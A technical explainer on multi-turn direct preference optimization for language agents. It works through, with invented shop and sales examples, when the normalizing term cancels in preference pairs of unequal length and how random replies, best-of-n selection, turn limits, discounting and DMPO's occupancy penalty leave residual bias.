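# Unequal conversation lengths and the leftover normalizer in multi-turn direct preference optimization

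## What is a multi-turn preference pair, and why must the normalizer cancel?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs. In each pair, a person, or a program standing in for one, has preferred one output to the other, and training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older procedure fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model by trial and error to earn a high reward. DPO skips both stages and trains on the pairs directly. It can do this because the theory's unknown normalizing term, which would take far too much computation to calculate, cancels when one output's score is subtracted from the other's.

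Rafailov and colleagues worked out the algebra for one answer to one prompt. Developers now also train models for tasks that take many exchanges, such as buying something on a website, solving a math problem with a code interpreter, or negotiating. In these tasks, a preference pair consists of two whole conversations, which rarely have the same number of turns, and it is no longer obvious that the normalizing term cancels.

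### A conversation as a decision process

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each moment the process is in some state, an agent picks an action, and the next state depends only on the present state and that action. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, and Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, both fit conversations into this mould in the same way. The state $s_t$ is the entire history so far, and the first state $s_0$ holds the task instruction. The action $a_t$ is a turn, meaning one complete output of the model, which may contain reasoning and a command as well as text for a reader. The other party then replies with $o_t$. This party can be a user, a web page or a code interpreter. The new state is simply the old one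 with the turn and the reply appended:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Since the history only grows, a conversation never returns to an earlier state. The model does not control the transition, which is the probability $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each possible reply.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the model produces turn $a$ after history $s$. A trajectory is a whole conversation or agent run, with $T$ turns numbered from $t = 0$ to $t = T-1$. Its probability is the product of all the turn probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and reply probabilities $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$.

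Preferences enter through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden score $r$, and the probability of preferring item $A$ to item $B$ is

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability. For conversations, Xiong and colleagues score the whole trajectory. In their simplest case, the score is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge would then prefer the wrong solution about a quarter of the time, which an answer-checking program never does. The DPO loss therefore rests on an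 assumption that is convenient but does not describe the judge in such settings.

### The single-turn derivation

The derivation of DPO has four steps. It starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, written here for a prompt $s$ and a single answer $a$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big].$$

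The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the one that training starts from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to strange outputs on which the learned reward is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

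This problem has an exact solution. The optimal policy takes the reference policy and reweights every answer by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective shows why. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The normalizer $Z(s)$, also called the partition function, is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. By the same identity, $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the highest value the objective can reach from $s$.

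Computing $Z(s)$ is hopeless in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the equation around and solved it for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The first term on the right is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which anyone with access to the two models can calculate with one forward pass through each. The second term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt.

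The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The preferred answer $a^w$ and the rejected answer $a^l$ respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(s)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$p(a^w \succ a^l \mid s) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^w \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^l \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l \mid s)}\right).$$

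Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. This is an ordinary classification loss, and minimizing it finds the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

An example with only two possible answers shows the cancellation. Let $\beta = 1$, let the reference policy give each answer a probability of 0.5, and let the rewards be 1 and 0. Then $Z = 1.859$ and $\log Z = 0.620$. The optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so the log-ratios are 0.380 and −0.620. Neither log-ratio equals its reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. If both rewards rise by 5, $\log Z$ also rises by 5 and the optimal policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal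 policy.

Now suppose the two answers came from different prompts with different normalizers. A constant $c = \beta \log Z(s^w) - \beta \log Z(s^l)$ would then remain inside the sigmoid. A loss that omits $c$ can fit the preferences only through the log-ratios, so a perfect fit would make their difference wrong by exactly $c$. The policy would shift probability between answers to compensate for a quantity unrelated to how good either answer is. The normalizer must therefore either cancel or enter the loss explicitly.

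### The same loss for whole conversations

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to agents that act over several turns, using a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization, or ETO. ETO first trains a base agent to imitate expert runs, then lets this agent attempt each training task and pairs its failed runs with the expert runs on the same tasks. If agent and expert both succeed, the pair is discarded because their outcomes don't differ. The DPO loss then trains the agent on the remaining pairs, and the cycle can then repeat with the improved agent. ETO scored higher than imitation alone in all three simulated environments tested: WebShop, a shopping website; ScienceWorld, elementary science experiments in text form; and ALFWorld, household chores.

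Their derivation treats the entire run as one long answer. The four steps go through as before, with the trajectory in place of the answer, and the normalizer becomes a sum over all possible trajectories. It depends only on the task instruction, which both runs share, and so it cancels. What remains is the logarithm of each trajectory's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The reply probabilities drop out of this ratio because both policies face the same environment. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, write out the resulting loss turn by turn:

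$$L_{\mathrm{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right).$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of turns in the chosen and rejected trajectories. In practice, a program runs the whole text through both models and counts only the tokens the agent produced, not the replies. Every turn has the same weight and the formula doesn't adjust for length, so a trajectory with twice as many turns contributes twice as many log-ratios.

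This loss is still in use. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies a trajectory-level DPO loss of this form to a planner that calls tools. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, still mention mismatched lengths as a known difficulty in applying DPO to agents.

### Branching from a shared prefix

The two runs in an ETO pair have only the instruction in common. The failed run may contain several good turns, and the loss lowers their probability along with that of the bad ones. Ma and colleagues add that when two conversations start from scratch, the better one may score higher because its partner was more accommodating, in which case the model has little to learn from it. Many developers therefore have the two conversations share their opening turns (the shared prefix) and diverge only at a chosen state (the branch point).

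Ma and colleagues do this with SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. They take conversations in which their agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal and ask GPT-4o to find the turn that went wrong. They then sample five complete new conversations from the history just before that turn. The best of the five becomes the chosen side if it beats the original.

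*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses forks to teach an agent when to call a "skill", a stored procedure it can load on demand. When the model is uncertain, the method forces one continuation to call the skill and another to skip it, and runs both to the end of the episode. *BranPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that branches in a similar way, explicitly links branching to DPO. It describes a good and a bad continuation of one fixed prefix as a preference pair conditional on that prefix, so the prefix takes over the role of the prompt.

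Branching also simplifies the ETO loss. The two sides have the same histories and outputs on the shared turns, so their log-ratios for those turns cancel, and only the turns from the branch point onward contribute to the loss.

But nothing in this procedure makes the two branches end together. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a run stops when the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit. A branch that goes well can finish at once, while one that goes badly may continue until the limit. Shi and colleagues observed that their fine-tuned models tended to repeat actions in the runs they generated, which can lengthen a run. When both branches succeed, Chen and colleagues prefer the one that took fewer steps after the fork, so the labelling rule itself guarantees a difference in length.

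Failed agent runs can be much longer than successful ones. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25.9 steps for failures and 17.2 for successes in a collection of 2,540 agent runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones.

The rejected side of a pair is not always the longer one. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also finds that failed runs are longer for every coding agent it examines, but this is partly because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer in 263 cases. This second comparison is closer to preference pairs because it holds the task fixed, although it compares different agents, whereas the two branches of a fork usually come from one model. Which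 side is longer therefore depends on how developers collect the data, but the two sides normally differ in length, as Ma and colleagues say.

In an invented preference pair, a customer asks a shopping agent for a grey wool blanket, and the two conversations differ after turn 1.

| Turn $t$ | Chosen conversation ($T_w = 3$) | Rejected conversation ($T_l = 6$) | $\gamma^t$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
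| 0 | searches for "grey wool blanket" | the same | 1 |
| 1 | opens the first result | the same | 0.9 |
| 2 | buys the blanket | returns to the results | 0.81 |
| 3 | | opens a second product | 0.729 |
| 4 | | opens a third product | 0.656 |
| 5 | | buys a cotton blanket | 0.590 |

The last column matters only for methods that discount, which multiply the contribution of turn $t$ by $\gamma^t$ so that later turns count for less. The ETO loss does not discount. For this pair, it compares the single log-ratio for turn 2 on the chosen side with the sum of the four log-ratios for turns 2 to 5 on the rejected side.

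Researchers disagree about whether that comparison is legitimate. Song and colleagues use a single normalizer for the whole task in their derivation, and it cancels at any length. Shi and colleagues object that the normalizer depends on the current state, which changes with every turn. Xiong and colleagues fix the number of turns in their analysis and note in a footnote that it varies in real conversations. The blanket example can show which terms still cancel when lengths differ. Both conversations pass through the states $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, after which the chosen one ends and the rejected one continues with actions from three more states.

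## What is left over when the two conversations differ in number of turns?

Researchers disagree about what remains partly because they define "the normalizer" differently. Some include only the reward of the current turn, while others include everything that may still happen in the conversation. The definition changes the residual, meaning the terms left inside the sigmoid after the rejected side is subtracted from the chosen one.

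We can check both versions by adding invented numbers to the blanket example. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a purchase ends the conversation. At the branch point $s_2$, the reference policy buys the wool blanket or returns to the results, with probability 0.5 each. After returning, it can only open the second product and then the third. At $s_5$, it buys either the cotton blanket or the wool one, again with probability 0.5 each. Buying wool earns a reward of 1, every other turn earns 0, and the shop always shows the same page after the same click. The chosen conversation therefore scores 1 and the rejected one 0, so a correct formula must give a difference of 1.

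### A separate normalizer for every turn

The most obvious extension of DPO applies the single-turn formula again at every turn:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z(s_t).$$

Every turn now adds its own $\beta \log Z(s_t)$ to the score of the conversation. The residual is

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \log Z(s_t^w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \log Z(s_t^l).$$

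The log-ratios for shared turns cancel, and so do the normalizers for shared states, including the branch point, where the two sides take different turns from the same state. In the blanket pair, this leaves one log-ratio and no normalizers on the chosen side, and four log-ratios and three normalizers, $Z(s_3)$, $Z(s_4)$ and $Z(s_5)$, on the rejected side. In general, if the conversations diverge at turn $b$, the chosen side keeps $T_w - b - 1$ normalizers and the rejected side keeps $T_l - b - 1$.

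In the invented shop, $\log Z$ is 0.620 at $s_2$ and at $s_5$, and zero at the two states in between, where no turn earns anything. The log-ratio for buying the wool blanket is 0.380. The log-ratios on the rejected side are −0.620, 0, 0 and −0.620. The difference between the two sums is 1.620, which is too large by 0.620, the sum of the three unmatched normalizers.

Equal lengths would not make the normalizers cancel. If the chosen conversation also had four turns after the branch point, three normalizers would remain on each side, and they would belong to different states. The objection of Shi and colleagues is therefore right for this formula, but it is about states and applies to conversations of any length.

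More seriously, the formula solves the wrong task, because its policy maximizes the immediate reward of each turn and ignores what follows. In the shop, it returns to the results with a probability of only 0.269, although half of the reference policy's runs from there still end with the right blanket. When the only reward comes at the end, as with the answer to a mathematics problem, such a policy would copy the reference policy on every turn that cannot finish the conversation. The objective that Shi and colleagues write down adds up rewards over the whole conversation, so repeating the single-turn solution does not solve it.

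### Solving the whole conversation

The correct solution works backwards from the last turn. Nothing follows that turn, so the single-turn solution applies, and the objective's maximum is $\beta \log Z$. This maximum is the soft value $V(s)$ of the last state. One turn earlier, each turn the model could choose earns its own reward and leads to a state with a known value, so the single-turn solution applies to the sum of that reward and that value.

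Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out the resulting recursion for a process with a reward at every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

The value is zero once the conversation has ended. $Q(s,a)$ is the best expected future reward after taking turn $a$ in state $s$, net of the penalty for later departures from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues use the same recursion for conversations with code interpreters, but give a reward only for the final turn.

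A normalizer still exists at every state, since $V(s)$ is $\beta$ times its logarithm. But the exponent now contains $Q$ where the single-turn normalizer has $r$, and this changes what happens in the sum. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_t).$$

So each turn brings in the value of its own state with a minus sign and the expected value of the next state with a plus sign. The expected value may differ from the value of the state that the conversation actually reaches. That difference is the reply surprise:

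$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

Solving for the reward and adding up all turns from the branch point $b$ gives

$$\sum_{t=b}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=b}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_b) - V(s_T) + \sum_{t=b}^{T-1} \delta_t.$$

The sum telescopes: the value of every state between the branch point and the end appears once with each sign and drops out. Both conversations share $V(s_b)$, so it also disappears when one side is subtracted from the other. The residual is

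$$\Big(\sum_t \delta_t^w - \sum_t \delta_t^l\Big) \;-\; \Big(V(s_{T_w}^w) - V(s_{T_l}^l)\Big).$$

Every surprise is zero if the same turn always gets the same reply, and both end values are zero if both conversations have really ended. When both conditions hold, nothing is left over, whatever $T_w$ and $T_l$ are, so the plain ETO loss of Song and colleagues is exact.

The shop's numbers confirm this.

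| State | Turn | Value of the state | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | buys the wool blanket (chosen) | 0.828 | 0.172 |
| $s_2$ | returns to the results (rejected) | 0.828 | −0.208 |
| $s_3$ | opens a second product (rejected) | 0.620 | 0 |
| $s_4$ | opens a third product (rejected) | 0.620 | 0 |
| $s_5$ | buys the cotton blanket (rejected) | 0.620 | −0.620 |

The chosen side sums to 0.172 and the rejected side to −0.828. They differ by exactly 1, even though one side has one log-ratio and the other has four. The two forced clicks add zero, so ten more would not change the result.

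The cancellation also holds when the judge dislikes long conversations. If each turn reduced the reward by 0.1, the values and log-ratios would shift, and the difference between the sums would become 1.3, with 1 for the right blanket and 0.3 for the three turns saved. This penalty is part of the reward, so the policy should learn it, unlike a leftover normalizer.

For deterministic replies, Zhou and colleagues give a formula that needs no recursion. The value of a state is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the total future reward and the average runs over the reference policy's continuations. At the start of the task, this is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the single normalizer that Song and colleagues obtained by treating a whole run as one long answer. Their approach therefore agrees with the backward solution in this case.

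### The same result for tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had already given a proof for single answers of unequal length in *From r to Q*. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Each action appends its token to the text, so the transitions are deterministic. The preferred and rejected answers can have different numbers of tokens, $N$ and $M$. The values telescope to the value of the prompt, which cancels, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

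Their proof requires both answers to start from the same state and end with an end-of-text token, after which the value is zero. They also show that, under these conditions, training can substitute any policy $\pi_\theta$ for the unknown optimum, because every policy is optimal for a reward equal to $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. This reward differs from the judge's reward only by a difference in value between successive states, which changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences.

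Only part of this holds when replies are random. The log-ratio still equals the reward plus the change in *expected* value, so the optimal policy stays the same, but the preferences change because a judge sees the reply that actually came. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore well, and they name multi-turn conversations as a promising direction. Their derivation supports this for a website that always responds in the same way, but it does not yet cover a customer whose answers may vary. Their experiments only cover summaries of Reddit posts.

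### What Xiong and colleagues prove

Xiong and colleagues extended the argument to conversations with outside replies. They split the score of a conversation with $H$ turns into $\beta$ times the summed log-ratios, the value of the prompt, and the sum of the reply surprises over the first $H-1$ turns. The value of the prompt cancels within a pair. The surprises usually can't be computed directly, because that requires knowing the value of every state.

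For mathematics with a code interpreter, they argue that the surprises are zero because the earlier text and code determine what the interpreter returns. The resulting loss, which they call M-DPO, has the same form as the ETO loss. They say it is "only valid upon deterministic transitions", and they expect it to be biased and to miss the optimal policy when replies come from a human or another language model. For such cases they propose estimating the surprises with a separate value network, but they did not build one.

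The paper also contains a theorem about random replies, but it is not a guarantee for M-DPO. The theorem bounds how much performance an online learner loses, over many rounds, compared with the optimal policy. That learner estimates both the reply probabilities and the reward, then passes them to an idealized solver that returns the optimal policy. M-DPO does not make these estimates or use such a solver.

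Like ETO, M-DPO masks the tokens of the replies, so they do not count in the log-ratios. Xiong and colleagues compared M-DPO with a version of DPO that counts the interpreter's output as if the model had written it. After repeated rounds of training, masking gave higher accuracy for all four base models, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on MATH, a harder set. This is decent evidence for masking, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because both versions compared conversations with varying numbers of turns.

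### Random replies

Treating the whole conversation as one answer gives wrong results when replies are random. Suppose a reply is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0.8 or one worth 0.2, so the expected value before the reply is 0.5. The single-normalizer derivation instead averages $e^{R/\beta}$ over the replies. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Ma and colleagues use, this gives a value of 0.73. In the corresponding "optimal" distribution over conversations, the good reply occurs 99.8% of the time. No policy can achieve this, because the model does not write the replies.

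The reply surprise in this example is +0.3 or −0.3. To see how it affects training, suppose a sales assistant can choose between two opening turns. It can suggest a more expensive blanket, which is the gamble just described, or make a plain offer that always leads to a value of 0.6. Only one closing turn is possible after each reply, so the final score equals the value. The plain offer is better on average, and under the optimal policy $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.1 lower for the gamble than for the plain offer.

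If the customer reacts well, the gamble scores 0.2 more than the plain offer, which is the true −0.1 plus a surprise of 0.3. If the customer reacts badly, it scores 0.4 less. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the gamble 55% of the time in the lucky case and 40% in the unlucky case, or 47.6% overall. A loss that ignores the surprise fits a difference of −0.098, which is very close to the correct −0.1 but not exact because the sigmoid is curved. Random replies cause little error here because the data contain both lucky and unlucky conversations.

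*Skill or Luck?* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent. It splits the total reward into a part that the real agent caused (skill) and a part outside its control (luck). In these terms, the log-ratios should reflect skill, while the reply surprises are luck. A judge who looks at the finished conversation scores both together.

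### Lucky winners

By definition, the reply surprise after a given turn averages zero, but only across conversations that haven't been selected for quality.

Suppose developers sample five conversations that open with the gamble, keep the best, and compare it with a plain offer. The probability that at least one of the five customers reacts well is 31/32, so the average surprise in the conversation they keep is about +0.28 rather than zero. The judge now prefers the gamble in 54.5% of pairs and the fitted difference becomes +0.18, so the loss ranks the two turns in the wrong order. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that uses both turns equally often, the correct policy gambles 27% of the time, while the policy fitted to the selected pairs gambles 86% of the time.

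Ma and colleagues' procedure involves this kind of selection. The partner in their simulated conversations, either GPT-4o or a copy of the agent, samples its words at random. Keeping the best of five continuations favours lucky replies, and taking the rejected side from low-scoring conversations favours unlucky ones. These errors have opposite signs, so subtracting one side from the other adds their magnitudes.

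Ma and colleagues worry that a winning conversation may have scored well because the partner was accommodating, which is in effect a concern about reply surprise. Branching late leaves fewer replies in which luck can affect the score, but it cannot remove the luck from those replies. They also found that the best conversations sampled from scratch scored higher than the best ones sampled from the middle, yet agents trained on the from-scratch conversations did worse. They attribute the higher scores to the larger range of possible conversations. Some of the extra score may be luck, though they did not measure this.

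Luck affects the total more in longer branches. Surprises at different turns are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of replies. Suppose a task is scored from 0 to 10 and each reply independently raises or lowers the value by 0.3. The best of five conversations then has an average total surprise of 0.28 after one reply and 0.67 after four. If long and short candidates are equally good on average, picking the best will therefore tend to select long ones. On a task scored between 0 and 1, the effect should level off, because the score of a conversation that has already gone well can't rise much further.

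Xiong and colleagues state that, with a probability of at least 0.9, the size of the total surprise is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. This limit is loose. For four replies with surprises of ±0.3 each, it is 2.4, although the total can never exceed 1.2. The 0.9 probability also applies only to a single conversation drawn at random. When the best of five conversations is chosen, the guaranteed probability that all five stay within the limit is only 0.5.

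Selecting by result does not always cause this bias. Xiong and colleagues select by result when they sample 30 solutions to each problem and pair a random correct one with a random wrong one. But their interpreter always returns the same output for the same code, so no solution is correct because of a lucky reply. An agent trained in a simulated shop with fixed pages would avoid the bias for the same reason, but one trained with live customers could have it because their replies vary.

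### Turn limits and discounts

The end values vanish only if the conversation has ended, and a run that hits a turn limit may stop before then. Xiong and colleagues use a limit of six turns in their experiments.

A turn limit does no harm if it is part of the task. The model can tell from the history how many turns have passed and take the limit into account, and no reward remains after the last allowed turn. A limit that exists only during data collection does cause a problem. Suppose a rejected run stops after six turns, but the finished agent will be allowed ten, and the last state is still worth 0.4 in future reward. The optimal log-ratios for this run already include that 0.4, but the judge saw none of it. A loss without an end value would therefore make the difference between the two sides too large by 0.4 and lower the probability of the stopped run's turns too much. Cutting a segment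 out of a conversation creates end values for the same reason.

If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per turn, the recursion becomes $Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$. The values still telescope if the loss multiplies the log-ratio of turn $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The value of the branch point then has the factor $\gamma^b$ in both conversations, so it still cancels.

If the optimal policy solves a discounted problem but the loss adds up log-ratios without discounting, the intermediate values no longer cancel. With deterministic replies, true ends and a judge who adds up undiscounted rewards, the sum becomes

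$$\sum_{t=b}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=b}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_b) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=b+1}^{T-1} V(s_t).$$

This leftover grows with length. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and three extra states worth 0.5 each, it is 0.15. If the judge also discounts, there is a further mismatch between discounted and undiscounted rewards. The simplest way to avoid these problems is not to discount. Rafailov and colleagues point out that earlier work linking rewards to $Q$ needed a discount factor below 1, and they prove the link for tokens without discounting.

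In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study a discounted version of DPO in which both trajectories are infinite, so their lengths cannot differ. Even so, their derivation relies on deterministic transitions to simplify the terms that would otherwise remain, and they describe this assumption as a limitation of their result.

### Does unequal length block the cancellation?

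Shi and colleagues write that the normalizer cannot cancel directly because $T_w$ and $T_l$ differ, and that the resulting bias grows with the gap between them. Ma and colleagues repeat the point and add that ETO lacks a formal guarantee.

In the equation both papers discuss, every turn adds the same constant, $\beta \log Z$, so $T_w - T_l$ copies of it are left over. The constant comes from an objective that penalizes changes in how often the model visits each state and turn, whereas ordinary multi-turn DPO penalizes changes in the policy at each turn. The subtraction is correct for that equation, but this does not make unequal length an obstacle for multi-turn DPO in general. Under the policy penalty, the normalizer of each new state is both added and subtracted, so extra turns leave no normalizer over unless they bring random replies, an artificial end or a mismatched discount. ETO therefore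 has a guarantee, though a limited one.

Unequal length alone cannot explain why the normalizer fails to cancel. The two answers in an ordinary DPO pair almost always differ in their number of tokens, so if unequal length were enough to prevent cancellation, DPO would fail on nearly every pair.

Equal lengths are not sufficient either. Ma and colleagues give both sides the same number of turns, but their simulated partners can still reply kindly on one side and harshly on the other. In the sales assistant example, both conversations have two turns, and keeping the best of five still made the loss favor the worse opening.

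## What does constraining the occupancy measure instead of the policy achieve?

Shi and colleagues' method, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), replaces the KL penalty on the policy with a KL penalty on the occupancy measure, which gives the share of an agent's visits that go to each state-action pair. This change is meant to produce a single normalizer that doesn't depend on the state. In a conversation, however, the new penalty is the old one with different weights on the turns. The normalizer is constant only because the derivation omits a constraint that every real policy satisfies.

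### The occupancy measure

For conversations of exactly $T$ turns, Shi and colleagues define the discounted occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} P_{T-1}(s,a)}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}.$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a model following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at turn $t$ and takes action $a$. The denominator makes the shares sum to one.

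Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give an intuitive interpretation of the occupancy measure for processes that never end. Suppose an observer has the same chance of stopping the process after every turn (10% for $\gamma = 0.9$) and records the state and action when it stops. The occupancy measure is the probability of recording each state-action pair. They also show that the expected discounted reward equals the average reward under this measure, up to a constant factor, so finding the best policy amounts to finding the best distribution over these pairs.

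Occupancy measures are usually hard to compute, because they depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Conversations are an exception when only a ratio is needed. The state is the entire history, so only one sequence of turns and replies leads to it, and the reply probabilities drop out of the ratio as they do in the ETO loss:

$$\log \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

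The log-ratio of two occupancy measures is thus the sum of the ordinary log-ratios up to and including the current turn.

### Where the constant comes from

The DMPO objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

This has the same form as the single-turn objective, with a pair of state and action in place of an answer. If $d$ could be any distribution over pairs, the single-turn solution would carry over:

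$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s,a} d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Ordinary DPO needs a separate normalizer for every prompt. An occupancy measure sums to one over all state-action pairs in the task, so constraining it requires only a single normalizer, $Z$.

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(d^*/d^{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Shi and colleagues add up the discounted rewards of each conversation and put the difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The residual is

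$$\beta \log Z \left( \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \gamma^t - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \gamma^t \right).$$

In the blanket pair, $T_w = 3$ and $T_l = 6$. The constants for turns 0 to 2 cancel, and those for turns 3, 4 and 5 of the rejected conversation remain. Without discounting, the residual is $-3\beta \log Z$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the remaining constants have weights 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590, so the residual is about $-1.98\,\beta \log Z$.

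The sign of $\log Z$ follows from the range of the rewards. Shi and colleagues assume that every reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is at least 1, and so is its average $Z$, so $\log Z$ is not negative. Because $e^{r/\beta}$ is also at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so is $Z$, which means that $\beta \log Z$ is at most 1.

A loss that ignores the residual teaches the model to favour longer conversations, whether they were chosen or rejected. According to the closed form, the optimal log-ratios of the blanket pair should differ by the difference in reward plus $3\beta \log Z$, but the loss fits a gap equal to the difference in reward alone. The chosen conversation in this pair is the shorter one, so the gap is too small and the long rejected conversation keeps too much probability. If the chosen conversation were the longer one, the gap would be too large, and the longer conversation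 would again get too much probability.

The size of the effect depends on the task and on $\beta$. In the invented shop, the reference policy's conversations last three or six turns, 4.5 on average, and 75% of them end with the wool blanket. If all turns have equal weight and $\beta = 1$, then

$$Z = \frac{3.75 + 0.75\,e}{4.5} = 1.286,$$

so $\log Z = 0.252$ and the residual is −0.76. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ rises to 0.82 and the residual becomes −2.46, although the total rewards of two conversations in this shop can never differ by more than 1. The direction can also change. If every turn cost 0.3, $\log Z$ at $\beta = 1$ would be −0.05, and ignoring the term would slightly favour shorter conversations.

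### The missing flow constraint

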